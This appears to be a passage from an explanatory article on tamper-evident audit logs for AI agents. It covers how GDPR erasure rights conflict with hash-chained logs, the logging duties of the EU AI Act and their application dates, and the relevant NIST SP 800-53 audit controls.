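Helwig's project limits the damage from bad notes by ranking the agent's sources. Running code and live output come first, followed by facts the agent has established in the current session, then documents and memory, and finally what the model learned in training. Before relying on an old note that names a function, the agent has to search the code for that function.

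### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

A log that nobody can change may contain names, addresses and messages that a person has a right to have removed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to correct data about them and, in many cases, to erase it. The company can refuse to erase data, for example, when another law requires it to keep the data or when it needs the data for a legal claim.

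Suppose the customer with the wrong plane ticket asks the booking agency to erase their data. Deleting the whole record would break the hash chain, and an auditor could not easily tell a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide the mistake. Three techniques reduce this conflict between erasing personal data and keeping the log verifiable.

**The log can store only a hash of the customer's details.** The agency keeps the details themselves in a separate database, where it can delete them without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash may still reveal the details. Someone who knows that a field holds an eight-digit phone number can hash all 100 million possibilities in minutes and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, because computing a keyed hash requires a secret key.

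Reviewers often need the full text, which they can't recover from a hash. The agency can keep the text in a separate encrypted store and give the key only to people who need it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest cropping screenshots or removing personal details from them before storing them.

If each customer's content is encrypted with its own key, deleting that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies in backups that would be hard to find. This works only if nobody has kept another copy of the key. The GDPR does not specify whether deleting a key counts as erasure, so a company should get legal advice before relying on this method.

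Each technique destroys some evidence. After the deletion, an auditor can confirm that a record existed at a certain time but can't read it. A dishonest agency could delete a key to hide what a record says, so the log should show who ordered the deletion, when and on what grounds. The remaining details may also identify the customer. Someone who knows when the customer booked could recognize them from a log entry for a business-class booking at 10:42.

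Personal data may also have spread into the agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia want the operator to keep the source conversation for as long as any note based on it survives, which conflicts with a request to erase that conversation. The links between records and notes still let the operator find every affected note and delete it or rewrite it without the personal data. If a developer has already trained a model on the conversation, these steps won't remove what the model learned.

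### What the law and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes and monitor the system in use.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system (Springlex).

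None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed when the three articles apply but not their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

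Many agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that manages servers could be high-risk if it served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. But under the 2026 amendments, a system used only for automation or to improve performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts timeouts for an online shop would probably not count as a safety component.

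Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention signatures, hash chains or copies held outside the company, but Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to be secure, which may lead companies to protect their logs better.

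Technical standards could eventually add more detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that lets companies presume they comply. That standard covers quality management, and the others are still in development.

US federal agencies use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by NIST. An agency applies the low, moderate or high set of controls depending on how much harm a security failure would cause. The catalogue covers computer systems in general and has no special rules for AI agents in this area.

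| NIST control | What it asks for | Required at |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9 | Protection of logs from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Low, moderate, high |
| AU-9(1) | Storage that allows each entry to be written only once | None |
| AU-9(2) | A copy of the log on a physically separate system | High |
| AU-9(3) | Cryptographic protection of the log | High |
| AU-10 | Evidence that ties a person or process to an action | High |

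The U.S. Department of Education (2025) lists AU-9 for all three levels and AU-10 for high only, and Open Security Architecture gives the levels for the additions to AU-9. NIST's guidance, quoted in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(3) Cryptographic Protection*, lists signed hashes as one form of cryptographic protection, so a signature on each record is optional even at the high level. The separate system in AU-9(2) can belong to the same organisation. A customer who wants signed receipts, or a hash held by someone independent, would therefore have to ask for them in the contract.
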